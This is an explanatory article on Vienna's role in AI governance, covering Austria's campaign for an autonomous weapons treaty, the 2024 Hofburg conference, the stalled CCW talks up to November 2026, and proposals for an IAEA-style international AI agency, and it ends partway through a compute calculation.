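# Vienna in AI governance: the 2024 autonomous weapons conference, the city's international organisations and its research

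## Austria's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, up to 2024

Vienna is the capital of Austria and the seat of several international organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writers on AI often propose as a model for a world AI agency. Austria's foreign ministry has long campaigned from the city for a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets, and in April 2024 it brought 144 states there to discuss one.

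UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In the views it submitted to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, Austria dropped "lethal" and defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. This definition covers a drone that is sent to patrol a valley and attacks whatever its software matches to a stored profile of a tank, but not one that a pilot steers by video link all the way to its target.

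Austria's reason for dropping "lethal" is legal. International humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, protects civilians against injury as well as death, so a weapon that only maims belongs under the same rules. Boulanin gives another reason in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*: lethality depends on how a weapon is used, not on its design, and an autonomous weapon can also do harm by destroying property.

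Austria's definition of autonomous weapons is deliberately broad. At UN consultations in New York, Austria (2025) argued for a functional and technology-neutral understanding, under which the parts of a weapon need not all be in the same place. The definition also covers older weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, though within narrow limits of type, duration and area. The usual example is ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Austria does not propose to ban everything its definition covers.

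### How one state can stop a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts its membership at 128. The convention's rules on particular weapons are in protocols that members add to it, such as those on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Campaigners want a protocol on autonomous weapons too. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. In 2019 the group endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

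The CCW decides by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of formal objection. This is less than unanimity, since a state can dislike a text and keep quiet. It still gives every member a veto in practice. Take a mandate, the decision that sets the expert group's task for the coming years:

1. The expert group's chair drafts a report with recommendations. Any delegation can object to any paragraph, and the chair then softens the paragraph, deletes it or goes home without an agreed report.
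2. The matter passes to the yearly meeting of members or, every fifth year, to a review conference. Most states there want the next mandate to read "negotiate a protocol".
3. One delegation objects to "negotiate". The president has no majority to appeal to. The CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer all decisions to Article 8 of the convention and set no number of votes that would carry a proposal.
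4. Time runs out. The majority can accept the weaker wording that the objector will tolerate, or leave the expert group with no mandate at all. It takes the weaker wording.

Boulanin's account of 2021 and 2022 closely matches this list. In 2021 Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the expert group's draft report, and the chair had to issue it as a summary on his own responsibility. The review conference that December largely renewed the old mandate. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia asked for a postponement, partly because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day session, delegations were still arguing about whether and how to meet, and the chair made the session informal. In July the Russian delegation spent much of the time on formalities and on the presence of civil society. The group adopted a report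 only after cutting nearly all its substance, leaving a recommendation to "intensify" the discussion. The mandate of November 2023 gave the experts up to 20 days over two years to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Russia was still refusing the word "negotiate" on 21 November 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

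The state that objects openly may not be the only one opposed. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, states can hide behind whichever delegation speaks up. A record of who blocked what therefore probably understates the resistance.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by majority vote before the full Assembly does. Ebo and Prizeman report that at the eightieth session, members voted on 49 of the 63 drafts the committee adopted. Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, but a majority of states can commission a report, put a subject on the agenda or open treaty talks under rules that allow voting. A majority can also adopt a finished treaty text, as it did in 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus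 on it. But it cannot make any state join a treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations, and the treaty binds none of them.

### What Austria wants the treaty to contain

Austria's 2024 submission follows the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons systems and regulate all the others. It proposes two prohibitions. One covers systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or sufficiently control. The other covers systems that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.

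Austria's wording on weapons that target people is weaker than the ban recommended by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law. The ICRC recommends banning all autonomous weapons that target humans, while Austria's text bans targeting them "in a manner that" violates dignity. A government could argue that some ways of targeting people do not violate dignity. It is hard to tell whether Austria meant to allow that argument, but the wording makes the text easier to sign.

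All other autonomous weapons would be lawful under meaningful human control, for which Austria sets several conditions. The people using the weapon need a functional understanding of it and an adequate assessment of the setting in which they will use it. These two conditions determine the necessary limits on duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. The operator must be able to judge the foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds. Developers and armed forces must repeat the assessment whenever the system changes, which matters most for software that continues to learn.

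A hypothetical example shows what the limits do. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds something to strike. Suppose one flies at 100 km/h and its sensor covers a strip 1 km wide. If it never crosses its own path, it searches 100 square kilometres in an hour, 50 in 30 minutes and 10 in six minutes. The operator wants to destroy lorry-mounted rocket launchers and has a recent aerial image showing three of them at the edge of a farming district, with no civilians nearby. The software compares heat and shape with a stored profile, and nobody confirms the strike.

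Shortening the munition's flight from 30 minutes to six reduces the area it searches by four fifths. If the district has one farm lorry per five square kilometres that the software would misclassify as a launcher, the long flight passes ten of them and the short flight two. Information about the area also has less time to go out of date. But a time limit alone does not restrict where the munition goes, and in six minutes it can be 10 km away, over ground the operator has never looked at.

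An area limit solves this problem by confining the search to the 10 square kilometres in the picture, so the operator at least knows the terrain. Without a time limit, though, the munition covers the same area five times in half an hour, and a lorry that was not there at launch may drive in before the fourth pass. The two limits work properly only together. Moyes (2021) argues in *International law and safeguarding human control* that a commander cannot make a real legal judgement without knowing the context, and cannot know the context unless it is limited in space and time.

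Capping the number of engagements changes nothing for a single munition, which can explode only once. It matters when the operator launches ten munitions with the same software, because they all share any error in it. A cap of two strikes for the whole group limits the damage from such an error, but it doesn't prevent the first strike from being wrong.

Limiting the type of target to launchers prevents the weapon from targeting people on foot and ordinary cars. It does not prevent an attack on a launcher whose crew is surrendering beside it, or on one parked next to a clinic. The target profile describes an object's shape and heat, but whether an attack is lawful also depends on what is happening around the object.

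No combination of the four settles whether the software works as the operator believes, or whether the military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians. Austria's submission also contains no figures. A six-minute limit may be needlessly strict over empty desert and far too long over a market town, and Moyes accepts that the rule needs some flexibility because some situations are more "knowable" than others. A treaty would probably have to require "sufficient" limits and leave commanders to judge what is sufficient, though opponents can reply that commanders already have that duty.

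### The case against a treaty

That reply is the oldest objection to the project. Boulanin sorts the proposals that states made in Geneva in 2022 by their premise. Those from the United Kingdom, from a group of six led by the United States and from Russia all rest on the premise that existing humanitarian law is enough. Attackers must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and refrain from attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, so a weapon that cannot meet those rules is unlawful. On this view, states should help one another comply through good practice and careful legal review of new weapons.

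Austria agrees that a weapon incapable of complying with humanitarian law is already illegal. In 2025 it argued that the law is nevertheless neither sufficient nor clear enough, because it was written for human beings, and that the Geneva talks had shown how much states differ over "control" and "predictability". Inadequate rules also limit what a legal review can achieve. Austria added that many disarmament treaties, including the CCW, spell out general humanitarian law for a particular technology. This seems right up to a point, since agreeing that the law requires control settles little if governments mean different things by it. But the same governments would have to agree on a meaning in a treaty, and they have not yet managed to do so in a report.

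Others say that it is too early for a treaty. Experts have not agreed on a definition of the weapons, and in 2022 the American delegation argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should first work out which limits they want and only then decide whether to make them binding. At an online conference that Austria held in 2021, Moyes, who heads the British campaign group Article 36, thought a definition was not vital and wanted states to start negotiating. Boulanin considered a working definition such as the ICRC's good enough for the time being. Austria itself uses the functional definition, which is nearly the same as the ICRC's and should not become outdated, because it does not depend on any particular technology. The difficulty now is how to define "meaningful human control". The American argument still has some force here, because Austria wants states to commit to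 a treaty before they know how strict that requirement will be. But Austria holds that the time for preventive rules is running out fast, and rules are harder to agree on once armies have bought the weapons.

The last objection is that non-binding commitments may work better than a treaty. The United States has issued a set of them, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States can join such a declaration without ratifying anything, and a country that builds the weapons is more likely to accept rules it helped to write than a ban drawn up by countries that do not build them. The nuclear ban treaty, which Austria championed, supports this objection because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

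Austria's submission calls the American declaration complementary and valuable. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat in Geneva, grants in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that it adds practical implementation, but he argues that soft law will not keep states from pushing the boundaries further. He expects a patchwork of national policies, with the most advanced states acting first and leaving everyone else to deal with the results. He writes that the hesitancy of a few states should not stop the rest from going ahead with a treaty. This argument leaves open whether a treaty without the main military powers would change what they build. Ebo and Prizeman lend Austria limited support. They think more flexible voting could plausibly win broad endorsement for some humanitarian-law norms, but that measures on possessing nuclear weapons need the possessors' consent.

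### From an online conference to a UN vote

Austria had run similar campaigns before. In December 2014 it hosted a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, part of the movement that led to the 2017 treaty banning them. On 1 and 2 October 2019 it brought together 133 states to discuss explosive weapons in towns and cities. Reaching Critical Will's *States commit to take political action on explosive weapons at Vienna conference* describes five expert panels at which the organisers discouraged prepared speeches, and a closing session where Ireland announced talks on a political declaration. Regional communiqués, a joint statement by 50 governments in the First Committee and a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president had built support beforehand. Austria and its partners later used all these tools in their campaign on autonomous weapons. In 2019,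 however, they settled for a declaration, the kind of soft law that Bilgeri now finds too weak.

Austria held the conference "Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems" online on 15 and 16 September 2021. Acheson and Pytlak (2021), in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*, report that the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it unacceptable for an algorithm to make life-or-death decisions. He wanted the technology industry to take part in the discussions but would not rely on its self-regulation to preserve human control, and he hoped for a first step towards a treaty. At that point Austria still meant to contribute to the Geneva talks. Belgium, which chaired the expert group, told the conference that the CCW was the right forum, and New Zealand's disarmament minister wanted to give it every opportunity.

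After the failed review conference of December 2021 and the lost sessions of 2022, Austria took the subject to New York. On 21 October 2022 it delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states, including itself. The United States and the United Kingdom were among them, which surprised people because the United States had a record of opposing new binding rules. Austria won their support with a text that endorses "internationally agreed rules and limits" without mentioning a treaty. States disagree over whether humans must exert control, judgement or involvement, so the text lists all three. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* attributed the statement's significance more to the politics around it than to its wording.

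Governments elsewhere went further during 2023. In February more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Fifteen Caribbean states adopted their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and Luxembourg, the Philippines and Sierra Leone also hosted regional conferences before the Vienna conference. On 5 October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to conclude by 2026 a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and restrict the rest (ICRC, *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*). They were still repeating the appeal in August 2026 (PBS, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

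Four weeks after the appeal, Austria, with 42 co-sponsors, put the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons to a vote. The First Committee passed it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records 152 votes in favour, 4 against (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia) and 11 abstentions, including those of China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye. Support fell from 164 to 152 mostly because ten fewer states took part in the December vote, and opposition hardly changed.

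The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others and to report by September 2024, and it put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. It did not open negotiations, so states could vote for it without wanting a treaty, as the United States did. Human Rights Watch, which itself campaigns for a ban, estimates that more than 100 countries regard a new treaty as necessary, and this is a better measure of Austria's support than the vote.

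Austria had meanwhile begun to plan a larger conference in Vienna. According to the VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), Alexander Kmentt, the foreign ministry's disarmament director, told a webinar on 16 April 2024 that Austria was holding the conference because the expert group's mandate was too narrow and it wanted a broader discussion with more states and with civil society. The conference would not produce a negotiated final document. On 17 April the Austrian parliament adopted an all-party motion, 3923/A(E), urging the government to keep working for a legally binding instrument. The conference opened on 29 April.

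## The April 2024 conference and what followed

The conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", took place over two days in the Hofburg, a former imperial palace. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. Austria called it the largest gathering so far specifically on autonomous weapons. A civil society forum, "Action at the Crossroads", preceded the conference on 28 April. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace group PAX organised the forum in partnership with the Austrian government. It included panels, discussions and art, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. Sixty of the coalition's campaigners also attended the main conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*.

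The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone sat on the opening panels with Schallenberg, and Human Rights Watch (2024) notes a message from Pope Francis. No minister from a major military power was on those panels. Delegates from the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom did speak in the sessions for national statements, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

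Four expert panels followed the politicians, on themes set out in the provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Vienna Conference 2024). One panel discussed where the technology is going and how it will change war. Another discussed how far the law depends on human decisions, and its speakers included the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Dröge, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Moyes argued there that states should prohibit any system that people cannot use under meaningful human control, and he told a side event that legal reviews of new weapons would help but would not be enough. The ethics panel discussed what happens when sensors turn a person into data and an algorithm then decides whether to use force. The last panel covered lessons from civilian AI and the risk of an arms race.

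An Austrian official co-moderated each expert panel with a colleague from the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the Philippines or Costa Rica. The last three countries had hosted regional conferences on the subject, and the Netherlands chaired the expert group in Geneva. Austria was evidently trying to link its conference to the regional ones and to the Geneva group.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Schallenberg told the opening session, "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation." J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and afterwards argued for international control of nuclear energy. Schallenberg used the comparison to warn that technology was moving faster than politics and that time to set preventive rules was running out. He spoke of a "ring of fire" from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel, and asked states at least to leave the decision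 over who lives and who dies to humans.

Writing in Ethik und Militär, Bilgeri, who moderated the panel on law, takes Schallenberg's Oppenheimer comparison to mean that there is still some chance of regulating the weapons before they spread. But he acknowledges that such weapons, or at least their precursors, already exist. Oppenheimer made his case for control after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so the parallel is perhaps closer than Schallenberg intended.

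The comparison with the nuclear bomb is weaker on how the weapons spread. Few states can make the material for a nuclear bomb, whereas Bilgeri expects armies all over the world to adopt military AI quickly. If he is right, rules for military AI are more urgent than rules for the bomb were, and harder to enforce.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the keynote. According to Article 36, he stressed that the targeting of people was the most pressing ethical issue. This concern is narrower than Schallenberg's because it does not cover a weapon that attacks only radars or ships, even if nobody could predict which ones it would attack.

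### What the chair's summary contains

The conference ended with a chair's summary, a document that the chair issues on his own responsibility without negotiating it line by line with the states present. António Guterres included the full text in the report on autonomous weapons that he submitted to the UN General Assembly that summer.

The summary largely matches Austria's submission on human control. Both say that people must understand a weapon and its setting before they can judge whether an attack is lawful. A system that nobody can adequately understand or confine to a specific context therefore cannot be under human control, and using it would be incompatible with the law.

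The short passage on targeting people calls the practice "a most pressing ethical issue", which Article 36 later quoted as "the most pressing". It does not recommend a ban, although Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC president, had asked the conference for one. The chair also warns that weapons that would have to tell one group of people from another depend on datasets and algorithms. Bias in these could lead to grievous errors, with the worst effects on people who are already marginalised.

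The chair warns that autonomous weapons could cause escalation in two ways. Governments may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers, and machines may react to each other. Suppose two hostile states post autonomous air defences along their common border, and one system shoots down a stray patrol drone. The other state's system registers an attack and fires at the launcher within seconds, and the first system fires back. Both systems have worked as designed, but the two states are exchanging fire before any officer has checked what happened. Speed is a large part of these weapons' military appeal, but the chair warns that it may leave no room for meaningful human control.

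The summary also reports "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the others. This is vaguer than the two prohibitions Austria itself had proposed. The summary gives no test for "ethically unacceptable", and states may stop agreeing once someone proposes one. Many of the governments that sent their views to the UN that spring supported two tiers, but others thought existing law was sufficient.

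### Whose commitment it was

*Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) attributes the closing summary to Schallenberg, the minister who chaired the conference. Bilgeri writes that Kmentt, the ministry's disarmament director, read it out, and Kmentt is the only speaker Reaching Critical Will lists for the closing session. So Kmentt was probably reading Schallenberg's text.

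The last sentence of the summary matters more. It affirms "our strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument. Stop Killer Robots presented this in its headline as a commitment by the conference, but the text does not support that reading. The summary's points are "exclusively" the chair's and do not affect states' positions. Just before the last sentence, Austria announces that it will submit the summary to the UN, and then "we" invite states to associate themselves with it. Since states are still being invited to join, "we" cannot already include all 144 of them.

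The commitment therefore belonged to Austria and to any state that signed up afterwards. Guterres's report, dated 1 July, lists twenty such states, including Austria. By August the number was 30, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article on the campaign for a treaty. That is about a fifth of the states that attended. The number of signatories is a poor measure of support, because Germany, Brazil and Mexico all called for treaty negotiations at the Vienna conference but were not among the first twenty.

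A pledge for the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent later repeated the sentence almost word for word. States and national Red Cross societies could sign the pledge, and those that did so made the commitment.

### Geneva or New York

The sharpest disagreement at the Hofburg was about where to negotiate. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI risks, called the CCW process "a dead end" because its consensus rule lets states such as Russia block anything meaningful. He wanted a new treaty negotiated in the UN General Assembly. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reports that Tallinn called the CCW "completely paralysed". Both added that a treaty would not stop anyone from building defences against autonomous weapons.

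Klare writes that most states at the conference shared Aguirre's view, and names twelve, including Austria, Belgium, New Zealand, Germany, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. Klare's "most" may be too strong, since fewer than 60 states made a statement, according to the speakers' list.

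Some supporters of a treaty still want to negotiate it in Geneva. Bilgeri describes a CCW protocol as the final remaining step, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand later proposed to negotiate one there.

The main argument for the CCW is that the countries with the most advanced weapons take part in its Geneva group, as several states pointed out in their submissions to the UN in 2024. They added that the group balances humanitarian concerns against self-defence. Several also feared that parallel talks would fragment the discussion. A protocol that included Russia and the United States would restrain more weapons than a treaty without them. But their participation helps only if they eventually agree to a protocol, and either country can veto one.

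In the Assembly, a majority could finish a text, and every UN member could help write it. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference that the major military powers lack the political will to engage and do not trust one another, and that states disagree over terms. Moving to the Assembly would remove the veto but would not solve these problems.

Spoljaric responded to the worry about absent powers by saying that treaties on weapons such as mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states have never ratified them. A few refusals, she said, should not discourage the rest. Mines are her better example, because most countries gave up anti-personnel mines even though Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning them. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the other side, since all three powers belong to it and states negotiated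 it by consensus in the Conference on Disarmament.

Even the mine treaty has limits as a model. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines. An army either has mines or does not, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state was respecting the norm.

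### From the conference to the 2026 talks

Guterres published his report on 6 August 2024. Klare and Liang (2024) report in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that it drew on the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. He repeated the 2026 deadline for a treaty and encouraged the Assembly to work on the subject alongside the existing talks. Campaigners wanted the sponsors of the 2023 resolution to go further that autumn and start negotiations.

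The sponsors chose a smaller step, informal consultations in New York. The Assembly provided for these in Resolution 79/62, adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and they took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, writes that they were meant to widen the discussion beyond what the Geneva group had covered and to let delegations with no seat there learn and take part. Beate Meinl-Reisinger succeeded Schallenberg as foreign minister in March 2025, and under her Austria maintained its position that existing law needs additional rules.

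In November 2025 the First Committee passed another resolution by 156 votes to 5. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the 2023 text. The draft that the United Nations circulated praised "substantial progress" in Geneva, where the Dutch chair had been collecting possible treaty provisions in a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session. However, SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found limited progress after more than a decade, with states still divided over definitions, regulatory approaches and the way forward.

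In September 2025 Brazil told the Geneva group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. A year later the number of supporting countries had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 76, of which 70 were members of the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the convention's 128 members, which would have been enough to open negotiations under the Assembly's rules but was not enough in Geneva.

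On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that the 128 countries had agreed on a text, including a definition of the weapons (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). This was more than the group had managed in 2022. But American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions, a process that one person familiar with the talks called "death by a thousand paper cuts" (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, one of the states that accepted the text, insisted that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

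### The decision of 21 November 2026

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference set up a group to negotiate a protocol in 2027. The group would meet for 25 days over three sessions and submit a draft by the end of that year. The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own and built on the elements agreed in September. It also kept the subject in Geneva, where the finished protocol would still have needed consensus. The seven states were apparently counting on a deadline to discourage obstruction.

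In the First Committee that month, 163 states voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That figure is a poor guide to how many would sign a treaty. Løvold cites a tally of 130 countries in favour of one, while Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 midway through the review conference.

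The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Guterres asked delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". After talks through the final night, Russia got "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" removed from the text.

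| | Mandate of November 2023 | Seven-state proposal | Decision of 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | negotiate a protocol | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time | until the 2026 review conference | 25 days in 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Legal form | open | binding | open |

The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now produce an instrument rather than just its elements. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Løvold points out that even if the experts finish, a later CCW meeting must decide whether their text becomes a binding protocol, and the same states can delay it again. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the dilution to opposition from big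 arms producers, including the United States as well as Russia.

The decision also means states will miss the 2026 deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric set and Austria endorsed. Rauf thinks the governments most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to pursue it outside the CCW. The precedent is the Oslo Process, in which Norway and like-minded states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions among themselves. In his view, whether anyone starts such a process for autonomous weapons depends on what the experts achieve by 2028 and whether the majority is willing to negotiate elsewhere if they fail.

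## The atomic energy agency as a model for AI, and other Vienna bodies

Vienna was a centre of diplomacy long before the Hofburg conference. The four Allied powers that had occupied Austria since 1945 withdrew in 1955, and that October the Austrian parliament declared the country permanently neutral. Vienna suited both sides in the Cold War because it belonged to neither bloc and lay about an hour's drive from the Iron Curtain. The IAEA set up its headquarters there in 1957, and the UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, followed ten years later. Austria then built a complex of towers near the Danube for the organisations and has let it to them since 1979 for a token rent. In 1980 Vienna became the UN's third official seat, after New York and Geneva.

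Of the Vienna bodies, the IAEA matters most for AI. Most people who cite it as a model want a new body with similar powers rather than an AI role for the agency itself.

### How safeguards work

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953. The University of Vienna historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and stop the bomb from spreading, but also to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks. The agency's statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires it to promote atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose.

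Most of the agency's inspections now rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology.

A state under full safeguards starts by declaring its nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that each facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of everything it holds, along with any changes since the last report. The agency then checks whether the figures add up. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg should hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg could be residue in the pipes, measurement error or theft,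 so the agency compares it with the error it expects from the instruments.

The agency judges a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The missing 0.4 kg is a twentieth of a significant quantity. But if a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

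The agency therefore supplements accounting with other checks. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits, and cameras record movements in storage areas. Inspectors also take swabs, which can pick up traces of undeclared material. Krawec attributes the system's success to this overlap, because a state that falsifies one record must make it agree with all the others.

If the evidence does not fit, the agency can ask for an explanation or a special inspection. Its board of 35 states can then report a breach to the UN Security Council. Unlike the CCW in Geneva, the board does not need consensus. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can still veto sanctions.

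### Who wants an AI counterpart

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries would follow. Less capable models, which at the time included everything OpenAI sold, would need no licences or audits.

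António Guterres soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. The advisory body he appointed was more cautious. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. It did not recommend an agency, but said that states might have to consider an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue, but neither has inspectors. Carnegie's forecast that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single one has held up well so far.

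Later proposals differ in how much of the IAEA they would copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that starts modestly and gains powers over time. Similarly, the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses more on the IAEA's monitoring system, which it would adapt to track computing power and give governments a "pause button".

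Altman again called for an "IAEA for AI" at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). By May, OpenAI was supporting a global body led by the United States, with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). This differs considerably from the IAEA, which has no leading country, and it is hard to see why China would accept American leadership.

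Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common ways to verify its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He listed nuclear energy among the technologies that earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

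The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is less keen. In April 2026, as a candidate to succeed Guterres, he said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* that international organisations do well when they have a clear mandate and provide a service that states need, as in civil aviation. He added that there was demand for more such bodies, but that AI was "a bigger debate than that".

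In July Grossi said more bluntly that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to manage it. RIA Novosti published the interview as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposed global control of artificial intelligence", 2026), but his words were milder than the headline. He favoured common criteria, and wanted to work with leading AI companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. An AI agency might do little more than that in its early years.

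### What inspectors could count

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example here is a run of exactly 10²⁵ operations, and it assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

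1. Dividing 10²⁵ operations by 4 × 10¹⁴ per second gives 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 290,000 chip-days.
3. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days therefore needs some 2,900 chips.

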